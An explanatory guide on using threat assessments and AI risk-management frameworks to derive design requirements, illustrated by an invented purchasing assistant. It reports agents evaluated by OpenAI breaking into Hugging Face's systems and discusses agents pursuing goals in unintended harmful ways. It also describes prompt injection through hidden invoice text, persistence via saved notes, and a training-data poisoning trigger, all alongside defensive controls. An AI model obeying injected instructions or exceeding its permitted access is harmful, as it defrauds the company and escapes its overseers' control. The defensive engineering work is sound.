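# Using threat assessments and risk-management frameworks in the design of AI systems

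## How a threat assessment relates to a design requirement

A threat assessment is a dated judgement of who or what could cause harm, with what intent and capability, and on what evidence. A design requirement is a testable statement of what a system must do, prevent or withstand. Governments, companies and research groups publish many threat assessments about artificial intelligence, but engineers cannot build from them directly. For example, even an accurate warning that criminals hide instructions in documents to hijack AI assistants does not specify which parts of a given assistant have to change or how to check the change. Risk-management frameworks, which are procedures for finding, weighing, treating and reviewing risks, help an organisation turn such a warning into a requirement, though they usually don't prescribe a technical design.

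The vocabulary for this work comes mostly from computer security and product safety, which use it slightly differently.

### Threats, hazards and risks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security guidance for federal agencies. Its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) defines a threat broadly as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, its assets, other people or the country through an information system. Sources of threat include human errors, equipment failures and natural disasters as well as hostile attacks. Safety engineers use a separate word, "hazard". *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, whether or not an attacker is involved. By this definition, a wet floor and a language model that occasionally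 misplaces a decimal point are both hazards.

It helps to reserve "threat" for harm that somebody intends and "hazard" for a source of harm that needs no attacker, because designers have to estimate them differently. NIST bases the likelihood of an event on intent, capability and choice of target when there is an adversary, and on historical evidence and other data when the event is an accident. Unlike accidental errors, such as misplaced decimal points, attackers can also adapt to a safeguard. If they notice it, they may wait, pick a softer target, add resources or change their method, which NIST calls threat shifting.

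A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit. It may lie in the software or in a procedure, such as an approval step that nobody has time to carry out properly. Risk is the chance of a harm combined with its severity. A control is any technical or organisational measure that lowers a risk. Residual risk is what remains once the chosen controls are in place, and there is always some. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable", and they warn that the public tends to take "safe" to mean protected from every hazard. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is tolerable, which threat information alone cannot determine.

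### Four kinds of document

Teams often use "the risk assessment" or "the threat model" to refer to several different documents. The table distinguishes between them, using invented examples about a purchasing assistant, an AI system that reads suppliers' emails and prepares payments for a company's staff to approve.

| Document | What it covers | Invented example of an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | Who or what could cause harm, across a sector or more widely, at a given date | Fraud groups have begun to hide instructions in invoices |
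| Threat model | How threats could reach the assets of one particular system | An emailed invoice enters the model's input, and the assistant can prepare payments |
| Risk-management framework | How an organisation finds, weighs, treats and reviews risks | Each risk has a named owner, who reviews it every quarter |
| Catalogue of controls | Measures that lower risks in many kinds of system | Compare every payment with a list of approved accounts |

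NIST's 2012 guide covers risk assessment, a second publication sets out a risk-management framework for information systems, and a third catalogues security controls. None of these can replace a threat model, because a threat model depends on where a component sits and what it connects to. Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) point out in *Publish Your Threat Models!* that the same component receives very different inputs on a private network and on the public internet. They call the threat model document the primary engineering record of a design's security analysis, but it doesn't need to be labelled a threat model. Bug bounty rules can serve if they show which threats the designers considered. A good threat model also lists what the design does not protect against, such as a dishonest administrator.

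### The four questions of threat modelling

Military planners were judging the intentions and capabilities of their enemies long before computers existed, and security planners assessed threats to buildings and valuables in much the same way. Computer security specialists adopted the practice and gave it more structure. In the 1990s researchers drew attacks as trees, with the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it on the branches. In 1999 Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote an internal Microsoft paper on threats to the company's products, and over the following decade Microsoft employees did much of the work of making threat modelling a routine part of building software.

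Much of that practice now uses four questions. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) has a team ask what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it did a good job. He refined the wording between 2006 and 2014 and defends it in detail. People often change the first question to "What are we building?", but Shostack objects that this brings the whole system into the analysis, including finished parts, which are the hardest to change. "What can go wrong?" lets people who have never heard of a threat taxonomy take part. Asking what to *do* about a problem, rather than how to fix it, lets a team consider all the usual responses to a risk, which are to mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer it. Sometimes the answer is to drop a feature, as in Shostack's example of a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity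 documents, which the company never uses again but must protect.

The closing question is whether the team did a good job. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement of principles by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, has "a good *enough* job" instead. Shostack grants that this version suits organisations that are just starting, but he thinks it draws attention away from whether the work improves over the years. For a designer the difference is smaller than it sounds, because answering either version takes evidence from something the team can test.

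### Why a learned model makes the questions harder

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software and can usually keep its instructions separate from the data it handles. When that separation fails, they can often restore it. In SQL injection, for example, text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by ensuring that the database engine never interprets the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. A model's behaviour comes from training, the same input can produce different outputs, and the developer's instructions arrive in the same stream of text as the email or web page it is processing. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in the input that the model treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the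 UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token (fragment of text). Developers can make a successful attack less likely by training the model to favour their instructions or by marking outside text as data, but he thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever eliminate the vulnerability completely.

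So the answer to "What can go wrong?" becomes a range of behaviour, including rare and severe cases, and the answer to "What are we going to do about it?" has to assume that the model will sometimes fail. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary, deterministic code that limit what the system can do. If the remaining risk is still too high, he adds, the task may not suit a language model. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, a post on the company's security blog, takes much the same position and calls residual risk an expected property of such systems. The post overstates the contrast with older practice, which it describes as assuming that engineers can remove risks entirely. Product-safety engineers have never assumed that, and Shostack's responses always included accepting a risk. The difference now is that confusion between data and commands,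 a familiar kind of flaw, no longer has a reliable fix. Microsoft also makes the important point that users over-trust fluent output and apply it where it does not belong, which causes accidental harm even without an attacker.

### One chain, from threat to residual risk

The purchasing assistant shows how the pieces connect. All the details and figures here are invented.

A threat assessment from this year reports that fraudsters send companies invoices with hidden instructions for AI assistants. The fraudsters want money, can write a convincing email, and have no access to the companies' internal systems.

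A **scenario** puts the events of an attack in order. A fraudster emails an invoice in the name of a real supplier, with a line of white text on a white background stating that the supplier's bank account has changed. The invoice enters the model's input, and the assistant prepares a payment to the fraudster's account. A clerk who approves sixty payments a day approves this one. NIST recommends scenarios over lists of single weaknesses because attackers often cannot use one weakness until they have exploited another. Here the model's error would do no damage if the assistant could not pay an account whose details arrived by email, or if the clerk's screen showed that the account was new.

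The team writes the requirement that, whatever text the assistant has processed, the system must not release a payment to an account outside the supplier register, and the assistant must have no means of editing the register. They choose this over "the assistant must resist prompt injection" because no finite set of test emails would settle whether the assistant did.

**Control.** ISO/IEC rank ways of reducing risk by priority: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Design comes first because its features tend to keep working, while guards can fail and users may ignore instructions. The team therefore designs the assistant without write access to the register. As a guard, they add a few lines of ordinary code to the payment service that compare each account number with the register and reject any mismatch. Last, they add a warning to the clerk,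 but they do not rely on it.

The team tests the design by sending the assistant 500 emails with hidden instructions. In 30 cases the assistant requests a payment to the fraudster's account, and the payment service refuses all 30. The team then replaces the model with a short script that requests this payment every time, and the service refuses every request. The count of 30 applies only to the model version tested. The result with the script does not depend on the model, so it still holds if the team changes supplier.

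**Residual risk.** A fraudster can still telephone an employee and talk them into changing the register. A dishonest supplier already in the register can hide text that inflates its own invoice. A manager with the authority to accept these risks must now do so in writing or pay for further controls.

The team words the requirement around the event, a payment to an unregistered account, rather than the fraudster, so it also covers events with other causes. NIST observes that the same event can have many sources, as when a server goes down because of an attack, an administrator's mistake or a power failure. The register check likewise stops most payments that go astray because the model misread a digit, a hazard that involves no fraudster. A record that links threat, requirement, control, test and result (engineers call this traceability) shows why the check exists to anyone who later considers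 deleting it to save time.

### With only a list, or only a framework

Suppose the team had stopped at a list of eighty threats to AI systems. The list would include theft of the model's weights, although the company rents its model and holds no weights. It would also include prompt injection, but without mentioning supplier registers or payment services, because whoever compiled it had never seen this system. The team could not tell from the list which threats to address first or when to stop. The Threat Modeling Manifesto calls staying at this stage "Admiration for the Problem" and treats it as one of the standard ways threat modelling goes wrong. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine similarly criticises the published taxonomies of AI attacks, and suggests pairing them with methods for describing the system, choosing defences and reviewing the result.

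A team with only a framework, by contrast, can appoint a risk owner, hold quarterly reviews and file the minutes, and still run an assistant that sends money to any account mentioned in an email. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening part of its AI Risk Management Framework, says the framework can help to prioritise risks but "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so an organisation without outside rules to follow must set a reasonable level for itself. It adds that where people cannot yet settle what is tolerable, a risk-management framework may not be readily applicable. NIST's 2012 guide likewise set no fixed level of rigour or format for results. This flexibility is deliberate, because a hospital and a video-game studio could hardly share one threshold, but it means that completed steps are weak evidence about the design.

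### Documents that have to change

A living document is one that its owner revises as evidence changes, with versions and a record of the changes. Without that record, "living" can mean little more than that someone may overwrite the file. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* has a two-number version system, a table that tracks each change, regular reviews, and a review with formal input from the AI community no later than 2028.

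NIST wrote in 2012 that the validity of any risk assessment is "bounded in time", because systems, threats and surroundings all change. Assessments of AI systems go out of date quickly because developers replace models within months. When the purchasing company takes a new model, its figure of 30 successes in 500 describes a product it no longer uses. If somebody also gives the assistant access to the company calendar, the old scenarios don't cover attacks that use the calendar. A review by 2028 may be soon enough for a general procedure published in 2023, but a threat model needs revision whenever the system changes, and a threat assessment whenever attackers do something new.

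Revisions can also have causes other than new evidence. The web edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now carries a notice that an update is in progress. One reason is that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction was not a finding that misinformation had stopped causing harm. If a designer bases a requirement on a passage that is later removed, they need the record of changes to find out why, and may have good grounds to keep the requirement.

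## What the main assessments and frameworks give a designer

A designer usually needs at least one source on threats, one framework and one catalogue of controls. Most of the material is free, but several of the main documents are drafts or under revision, so it helps to check the version before using one.

The American documents also now use two terms for AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, the new term covers everything that US law already defined as AI, and older documents keep their wording. An "SI system" in a federal document may therefore be something as ordinary as a spam filter. NIST is changing its vocabulary, according to a notice on its *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* page, and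 new guidance such as NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) already uses SI. Anyone searching for these documents should try both terms.

### Catalogues of attacks

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a free online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, arranged as a matrix. Each column is a tactic, meaning what the attacker wants at some stage of an attack, such as a first foothold or a copy of the data. The techniques that can achieve it are listed underneath. Every technique has an identifier, so two teams that write AML.T0051 both mean prompt injection. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE paper on choosing security controls, includes a version of the matrix that lists prompt injection under four tactics, because an attacker can use it to get in, stay in, gain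 privileges or avoid detection.

A designer can turn those columns into questions. In the earlier example, the fraudster's invoice redirected a single payment. Using the column for staying in, which MITRE calls persistence, the designer could ask about a worse attack, in which the assistant copies the hidden instruction into its saved notes on a supplier and obeys it again every month.

MITRE updates ATLAS often but irregularly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists updates in eighteen different months between June 2021 and October 2025, five of them in 2025. Version 5.0.0, released in autumn 2025, contained 66 techniques and 33 case studies. By November, version 5.1.0 contained 84 techniques and 42 case studies, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI. The guide also mentions a version 5.4.0 from February 2026. Attackers are unlikely to have developed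 eighteen new techniques in a few weeks, so the growth probably reflects how fast contributors were cataloguing them. Because the contents change this quickly, a threat model that cites ATLAS should give the version number.

Since version 5.0.0, MITRE has also graded the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means that researchers have made it work in an academic setting, "demonstrated" that somebody has made it work on a realistic system, for example in an authorised mock attack, and "realized" that attackers have used it in a real incident. MITRE recently added a filter for these grades to the catalogue (Cunningham, 2026). The filter helps a team with little time, but a team that keeps only the realized techniques will miss those that attackers have not yet used in a real incident. The grade also describes the technique in general, so a technique that criminals have used many times on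 other systems may still be impossible to use on the one being designed.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers much of the same ground, and designers will find it most useful for its definitions. It treats predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, separately from generative AI. It classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The purchasing team can describe its fraudster in the same terms, so that whoever tests the assistant later knows what to imitate: someone who wants a forbidden payment, can put text into the model's input, and can't see the model's weights or the developer's instructions.

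NIST published the first edition in January 2024 and the current one in March 2025. In November 2026 it released a draft with the same title and a new number, SP 2400-102e2026 (NIST, 2026). The draft concentrates on agents, AI systems that take actions with tools, and separately indexes attacks on them. NIST set a comment deadline of 18 December 2026. The draft is a good place to look for threats a team has missed, but contracts should cite the 2025 edition, because NIST may still change the draft's terms.

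The OWASP Foundation, a non-profit community of software security specialists, publishes much shorter lists. The 2025 edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, published in November 2024, covers products built around language models and lists prompt injection first. It also includes "excessive agency", giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs. Excessive agency describes the purchasing assistant's design fault better than prompt injection does, because the team can remove a permission but not the model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads. A separate *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, from December 2025, includes hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory.

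OWASP's entries include attack examples and advice on prevention, and a team can read a whole list in an afternoon, so the lists are the best starting point for people new to the subject. Volunteers choose and rank the entries largely by expert judgement, so the order is a poor guide to how often each attack happens. Each list stops at ten by publishing convention, and may leave out a problem that matters for a particular product.

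### Surveys and reports of misuse

The MIT AI Risk Repository covers a wider range of risks. Researchers at MIT and partner institutions released it in August 2024 with 777 risks taken from 43 earlier classifications, and later updates brought the total to more than 1,600. They sort each risk by cause (a person or an AI system, on purpose or by accident, before or after release) and by subject, in seven domains. A security team that has thought only about attackers can filter for accidents and see which risks it left out. The number of entries on a risk shows how often authors have written about it, not how likely it is.

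The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, sets out what researchers know about general-purpose AI. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group of more than 100 experts who wrote it, with the backing of over 30 governments. The full report appears yearly, with shorter updates in between. It covers misuse, malfunctions and effects on society, along with the evidence on how well safeguards work. A designer can take from it a set of assumptions about what attackers can do with current models, though it won't directly supply requirements for a purchasing assistant. These assumptions need checking against newer sources as models improve.

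AI companies and national agencies report on what attackers are doing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish accounts of people who misused their models. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published an assessment of how AI would change cyber attacks up to 2027. The EU's cybersecurity agency reports on the threat landscape every year, and several agencies have issued joint guidance on agentic AI. Designers can base scenarios on the recent, concrete events in these reports. However, a company sees only the misuse it detects on its own service, and an agency may rely on intelligence it can't publish.

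### Five tests of a source

A designer should check the scope of each source before building on it. AI 100-2 deals with attacks, so it won't help with a model that misplaces decimal points. Kressel and colleagues leave out fairness, explainability and reliability because they regard these as separate from security. Such omissions are not evidence that the risks are small.

An assessment is only as current as its evidence, which is often months older than the publication. A 2023 statement about what attackers can do with a language model is useless as a current estimate, though it may help explain an old design decision.

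Under **evidence**, a designer checks whether a claim comes from an incident, a test or somebody's judgement. MITRE grades each technique on this basis. Many other lists mix all three without distinguishing them, so the reader has to follow the references. A threat with thin evidence can still deserve a requirement if the harm would be severe and the control is inexpensive.

A publisher's interests affect what a report includes and how alarming it sounds. Vectra AI sells products that detect attacks, and it calls ATLAS "the definitive machine learning security framework". The version numbers it gives are useful, but that description is advertising. AI companies want to appear vigilant but not dangerous, and it is hard to tell which concern has more influence on a given report. Public bodies answer to political leaders, as the White House's instructions to NIST show. All these sources can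 still be useful, but it is worth checking whether a source with different interests reports the same finding.

Finally, a designer gets a **revision record**. On its page for AI 100-2, NIST noted on 1 April 2025 that it had corrected the file to update author affiliations and improve the descriptions of the figures, and on 3 June it noted an error on page x. Because NIST records corrections this minor, a designer can reasonably expect it to record a changed definition too.

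### Frameworks for managing the work

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size and sector. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" means setting policies and responsibilities throughout the organisation, "map" means describing a system's context and risks, "measure" means assessing those risks, and "manage" means dealing with them. A separate playbook suggests actions for each function. A designer can use these functions to order the work and divide it among people. The purchasing team would use "map" to write down who relies on the assistant and who loses money if it fails.

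NIST doesn't seem to have published the revision of its framework that the White House requested in July 2025. In August 2026 NIST still described it on its site as in progress. Version 1.0, from January 2023, therefore remains the one to use.

Profiles adapt the general framework to one technology or sector. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page dates the generative AI profile to 26 July 2024. The profile names twelve risks and proposes more than 200 actions. One risk is confabulation, where a model confidently produces false content. Another, "human-AI configuration", includes people relying too much on a system, as a clerk who approves sixty payments a day might. Kressel and colleagues reproduce the twelve risks but credit them to the main framework, which does not list them. NIST has also begun a profile for critical infrastructure and published a concept note for it in April 2026.

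Companies that already run a security programme may get more from NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (the Cyber AI Profile, or IR 8596). According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the December 2025 draft adds considerations about AI to the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. It covers the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and defence that uses AI. A security manager can therefore extend an existing plan instead of starting a second one. NIST held three online working sessions on the profile in April and May 2026, and its project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, gives the status as "Reviewing Comments". Because the profile is still a draft, a team that adopts it now will probably have to redo some of the work.

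Two of the frameworks are international standards sold by ISO and IEC, which normally review their standards every five years. *ISO/IEC 23894* (2023) is guidance that applies ISO's general risk-management standard to AI. Its annexes list objectives and sources of risk particular to AI, which a designer can use as prompts for their own risk assessment. *ISO/IEC 42001* (2023) sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets these requirements. The standard includes a list of controls, and the organisation has to justify each one it leaves out. Recording these reasons is worthwhile even without certification, because a year later an unexplained omission looks the same as an oversight.

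Article 9 of the EU AI Act is binding law, unlike the other frameworks here. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life. The provider must:

- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
- estimate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse;
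- assess further risks that emerge from monitoring after the system is on the market;
- adopt measures against the risks, and judge the residual risk acceptable.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act ranks measures in an order similar to the one in ISO/IEC's safety guide, but adds training to the information for users. It also requires providers to test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. Any designer can adopt this rule to guard against the tendency to choose a threshold that the system passes after seeing the results.

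These duties were due to start applying in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The purchasing assistant probably falls into neither group, but it would fall into the first if the company adapted it to screen job applicants. Developers of the most capable models have other documents to consider, including their own safety frameworks and the EU's Code of Practice.

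### Functions, life cycle or threats

The documents divide the subject differently, which affects what a team is likely to miss. NIST's AI framework and its Cybersecurity Framework divide it by function, meaning what the organisation does. Functions stay the same when the technology changes, and managers can assign them to departments. But this splits a single attack across several functions. Data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, would come up under "map" as a risk, under "measure" as a test and under "manage" as a control. Three departments might each assume that another was handling it.

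A life-cycle approach is organized by time instead, from data collection through training and release to retirement. Article 9 covers a system's whole life in this way, and NIST's older framework for information systems has seven steps, from preparation to monitoring. This approach fits a project plan and places data poisoning before training, when a team can prevent it most easily. It works less well for a company that rents its model and so joins the life cycle halfway through, or for an attack such as a hidden instruction that enters the assistant's notes on Monday and takes effect on Thursday.

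Threat-based sources such as ATLAS and the OWASP lists lead most directly to tests, because every entry describes something a tester can try. They also go out of date fastest. Using them encourages a team to treat the list as complete, which leaves the team exposed to new attacks and to accidents that involve no attacker.

For engineering work, the threat-based approach is the best of the three to start from because it requires a specific answer about a specific system. The other two are useful as checks on it. Keeping three separate registers would be a mistake because they will become inconsistent within a few months. One register is enough if each row is a threat or hazard, with extra columns for the life-cycle stage at which the team acts and the person responsible.

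### From a threat to a control

Many control lists start from NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls and enhancements for information systems in general. An overlay is a set of controls selected from the catalogue and adapted to one kind of system. NIST is preparing overlays for five uses of AI: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

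Progress has been slow. In 2025 NIST aimed to publish the first public draft early in its 2026 financial year, which began that October. In early December 2026 the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI. NIST (2026) circulated that outline in January for comment on its structure and first choice of controls. The page has no draft of the overlay for single agents, which is the one the purchasing assistant needs.

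SAFE-AI fills part of the gap. Kressel and colleagues identify 100 controls from SP 800-53 that AI may affect. For each threat, they assign controls to four parts of a system: its environment (networks, computing and storage), the AI platform (application software and operating system), the model, and the data used to train or tune it. Each entry explains the concern, describes the residual risk and gives a related ATLAS identifier. Another appendix lists questions for assessors to ask a system's owner.

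The entry on data poisoning shows how this works. Kressel and colleagues warn that an attacker may embed a trigger that later makes a model give the wrong answer, and that such a trigger may be hard to detect. Suppose the purchasing company also trains a small model to flag suspicious invoices, using 10,000 past invoices and the clerks' decisions on them. (The company and all its figures are invented.) A dishonest supplier could send hundreds of harmless invoices with an odd reference number. The clerks approve them, and the model learns that the odd number means "safe". The supplier then puts the same number on a fraudulent invoice.

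| Part of the system | Controls in the SAFE-AI entry | Requirement that the team derives (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | SC-7, boundary protection; SC-8, protection of data in transit | The training server accepts data only from the invoice archive |
| AI platform | None | None |
| Model | SC-8 | The payment service loads a new model file only if its digital signature is valid |
| Data | AC-14, actions allowed without logging in; CM-7, least functionality; SC-8; SI-4, monitoring; SI-10, input validation | Nobody can add or relabel an invoice without logging in, and no supplier provides more than 100 of the 10,000 |

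The team can test the per-supplier limit by adding 300 invoices from one supplier to a copy of the archive and checking that no more than 100 reach the training run. It records the threat in its threat model as AML.T0020, the ATLAS identifier for poisoned training data, beside the requirement and the test.

SAFE-AI's note on residual risk is the most valuable part of this entry. Kressel and colleagues point out that the data used as "ground truth", the standard of correctness, may be incomplete or unrepresentative, in which case cleaning the rest of the data won't help. In this company the ground truth is whatever the clerks approved. If a clerk approved a fraudulent invoice, the archive holds it as an example of a good one. None of the controls in the table fixes this, so the team also has an accountant recheck a random sample of approved invoices before each training run.

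The example also shows how much the mapping leaves to the designer. SI-10 requires checking that inputs are valid, but the team had to decide what makes a training invoice invalid, and the limit of 100 is its own guess. The entries are also inconsistent. For model poisoning, SAFE-AI recommends access control, continual testing and performance baselines, but the only control it assigns is SR-3, on supply chains. For the loss of a model, its main text names three controls for the environment, while its table lists four. SAFE-AI works well as a set of prompts for designers, but a team that copied its control numbers into a plan without reading the prose would miss a good deal of its advice.

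### Choosing a set

The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Source | Version to use | How often it changes | What a designer can take from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | The latest release, cited by number | Several times a year | Identifiers, case studies, grades of evidence |
| OWASP lists | Language models, 2025 edition; agents, December 2025 | Irregularly, by edition | A checklist for a first review |
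| AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues | March 2025; new draft November 2026 | Every one to two years so far | Definitions, terms for describing an attacker |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | The latest online version | Periodically | A check for forgotten risks, including accidents |
| *International AI Safety Report* | February 2026 | Yearly, with shorter updates | Assumptions about capabilities and safeguards |
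| Company and agency threat reports | The latest | From several times a year to yearly | Recent events for scenarios |
| AI Risk Management Framework, by NIST | 1.0, January 2023 | Revision in progress | An order of work, a division of responsibilities |
| Generative AI profile, by NIST | July 2024 | No fixed schedule | Twelve risks with suggested actions |
| Cyber AI Profile, by NIST | Draft, December 2025 | Comments under review | A link to an existing security programme |
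| ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 | 2023 | Review every five years | Sources of risk; a management system that auditors can certify |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | By legislation | Legal duties for high-risk systems |
| SP 800-53 overlays, by NIST | Outline for predictive AI only | In development | Early ideas about controls |
| SAFE-AI, by Kressel and colleagues | April 2025 | No fixed schedule | Links from threats to controls, notes on residual risk |

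A small team doesn't need all of these. For the purchasing assistant, it could reasonably use the OWASP list for agents as a first pass, ATLAS for the details of each attack that seems relevant, the generative AI profile for accidents and over-reliance, and SAFE-AI for controls. The company can keep its existing risk procedure, provided that someone with authority over the budget has to sign for the residual risk. The team can leave the Cyber AI Profile and the overlay for single agents until NIST has finished them.

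## Finding the threats that apply to one system

A team that consults three or four of these sources will soon have more threats than it can design for. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) complain in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* that the lists give little or no guidance on which entries apply to a given use. In their view, the use determines which risks matter. A model that occasionally invents a detail does little harm when it summarises a film review for one reader, but may do a great deal when it summarises a contract. So a team has to describe its system before it can shorten the list. It also helps to know the broad families of threat in advance, because security engineers tend to consider only attackers.

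### Five families of threat

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) divides catastrophic risks from AI into misuse, accidents and structural risks (those that come from economic, political and social forces). Designers need to divide accidents further, because a misread digit and an agent that works around a rule to finish its task call for different controls. Security catalogues add attacks on the AI system itself. The result is five families of threats: attacks on the system, misuse by its users, harmful actions that nobody instructed, errors and failures, and harms from wide adoption.

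In an attack on the system, somebody changes what the system takes in or learns from. Attackers can combine old and new methods. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) gives the example of an ordinary code-injection flaw that lets an attacker alter a model's input and so carry out prompt injection. The evidence for this family of attacks is strong and includes real incidents recorded in ATLAS, but for some attacks, such as planting triggers in training data, it still comes largely from experiments.

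In misuse, the system does what its user asks, but the user wants something harmful, so reliability tests won't reveal the problem. Criminals already misuse AI systems, as in the extortion case that Anthropic reported. The evidence on whether models can help with biological weapons comes from tests of what the models can do.

An agent given a legitimate goal can also pursue it in a harmful way. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) points out that AI systems may satisfy their objectives in ways their designers did not anticipate, so a diagram of known component failures will not include these routes to harm. This happened outside the laboratory in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The extreme case, in which an AI system accumulates resources and takes control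 from people, is still theoretical.

Errors and failures are the most familiar family of threats. A model misreads or invents a figure, or the software around it drops a message, and somebody relies on the result. Designers usually don't know the error rate for their own system because, as Piorkowski and colleagues note, benchmarks mostly ignore how people use the model.

Wide adoption can cause harm even if each system works acceptably on its own. If thousands of companies rent the same model, one well-made hidden instruction may succeed against all of them, and one outage stops them all. Koessler and Schuett also mention competition that leads developers to cut corners on safety. These mechanisms are plausible, but the case for the worst outcomes is mostly theoretical, and nobody can confirm it by examining a single system. A designer can usually change only their own system, for instance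 by keeping a way to work without the model.

One incident may belong to two families. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who uses prompt injection to get past a content filter while also copying out training data. The families are meant to help a team notice what it has forgotten, so arguing about where an entry belongs is a waste of time.

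### Describing the purchasing assistant

Threat modellers usually begin with a data flow diagram. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) lists the diagram's elements as external parties, processes, data stores, the data flows between them, and trust boundaries. Trust boundaries are the points where data or commands pass between parts of the system that the designers trust to different degrees. For the purchasing assistant, a description in words is enough. Everything about the company is invented.

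1. A supplier emails an invoice to a shared mailbox.
2. The assistant's software combines the email with the company's instructions and any saved notes on that supplier, and sends all of this to a model on the provider's servers.
3. The model returns a query. The software runs it on the order database, using an account that can read every department's orders, and adds the result to the model's input.
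4. The model returns a draft payment with an amount, an account number and a reference line. The software passes the draft to the payment service, and may save a new note on the supplier.
5. The payment service compares the account number with the supplier register and shows the draft to a clerk. A draft above €10,000 also needs a second clerk.
6. Once the clerks approve, the payment service instructs the bank. The supplier later sees the payment and its reference line on a bank statement.

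Clerks can also type questions to the assistant, such as whether an order is still open.

The team marks trust boundaries at the mailbox, the provider's servers, the order database and the payment service. Because the model does not reliably separate the supplier's text from the company's instructions, the team treats everything it returns, including queries and notes, as text the supplier might have written. In *STRIDE-AI* (2026), a method for assessing generative AI, analysts tag "probabilistic trust boundaries" on the diagram, and the model's output is a good place for such a tag.

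Next the team lists the people and organisations involved, with what each can reach.

| Actor | Can add or change | Can read |
|---|---|---|
| Outside fraudster | Emails, and so part of the model's input | Nothing inside the company |
| Registered supplier | Emails, including invoices for real orders | Payments it receives, with their reference lines |
| Clerk | Questions to the assistant, approvals | Draft payments, orders of the clerk's own department |
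| Keeper of the supplier register | Suppliers' account numbers | The register |
| Model provider | The model | Everything the company sends to it |

The table includes the provider, although nobody suspects it of fraud. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues advise teams to write down and justify their assumptions about components they cannot inspect. Here the team assumes that the provider will give notice before it changes the model. When the team checks the contract, it finds that the provider promises notice only before it withdraws a model.

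### Shortening the list

The team now checks, for each entry in its sources, whether one of these actors or an accident could cause the event through one of the flows. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) think a checklist significantly lowers the chance of overlooking a risk, but they warn that their own catalogue, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, is not exhaustive. Chang and colleagues rate ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy of attacks and the OWASP lists on seven dimensions and find gaps in each, for example in how they deal with several agents working together. Only the framework from their own employer scores "yes" on all seven, so the ratings are more useful for finding possible gaps than for judging the frameworks.

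When the team discards a threat, it writes down the reason and what would reopen the question. The entry for theft of model weights might read, "We rent the model. Reopen if we host one ourselves." The reason should be a fact about the system that somebody can check later. "Unlikely" is not good enough at this stage because the team has not yet estimated any likelihoods.

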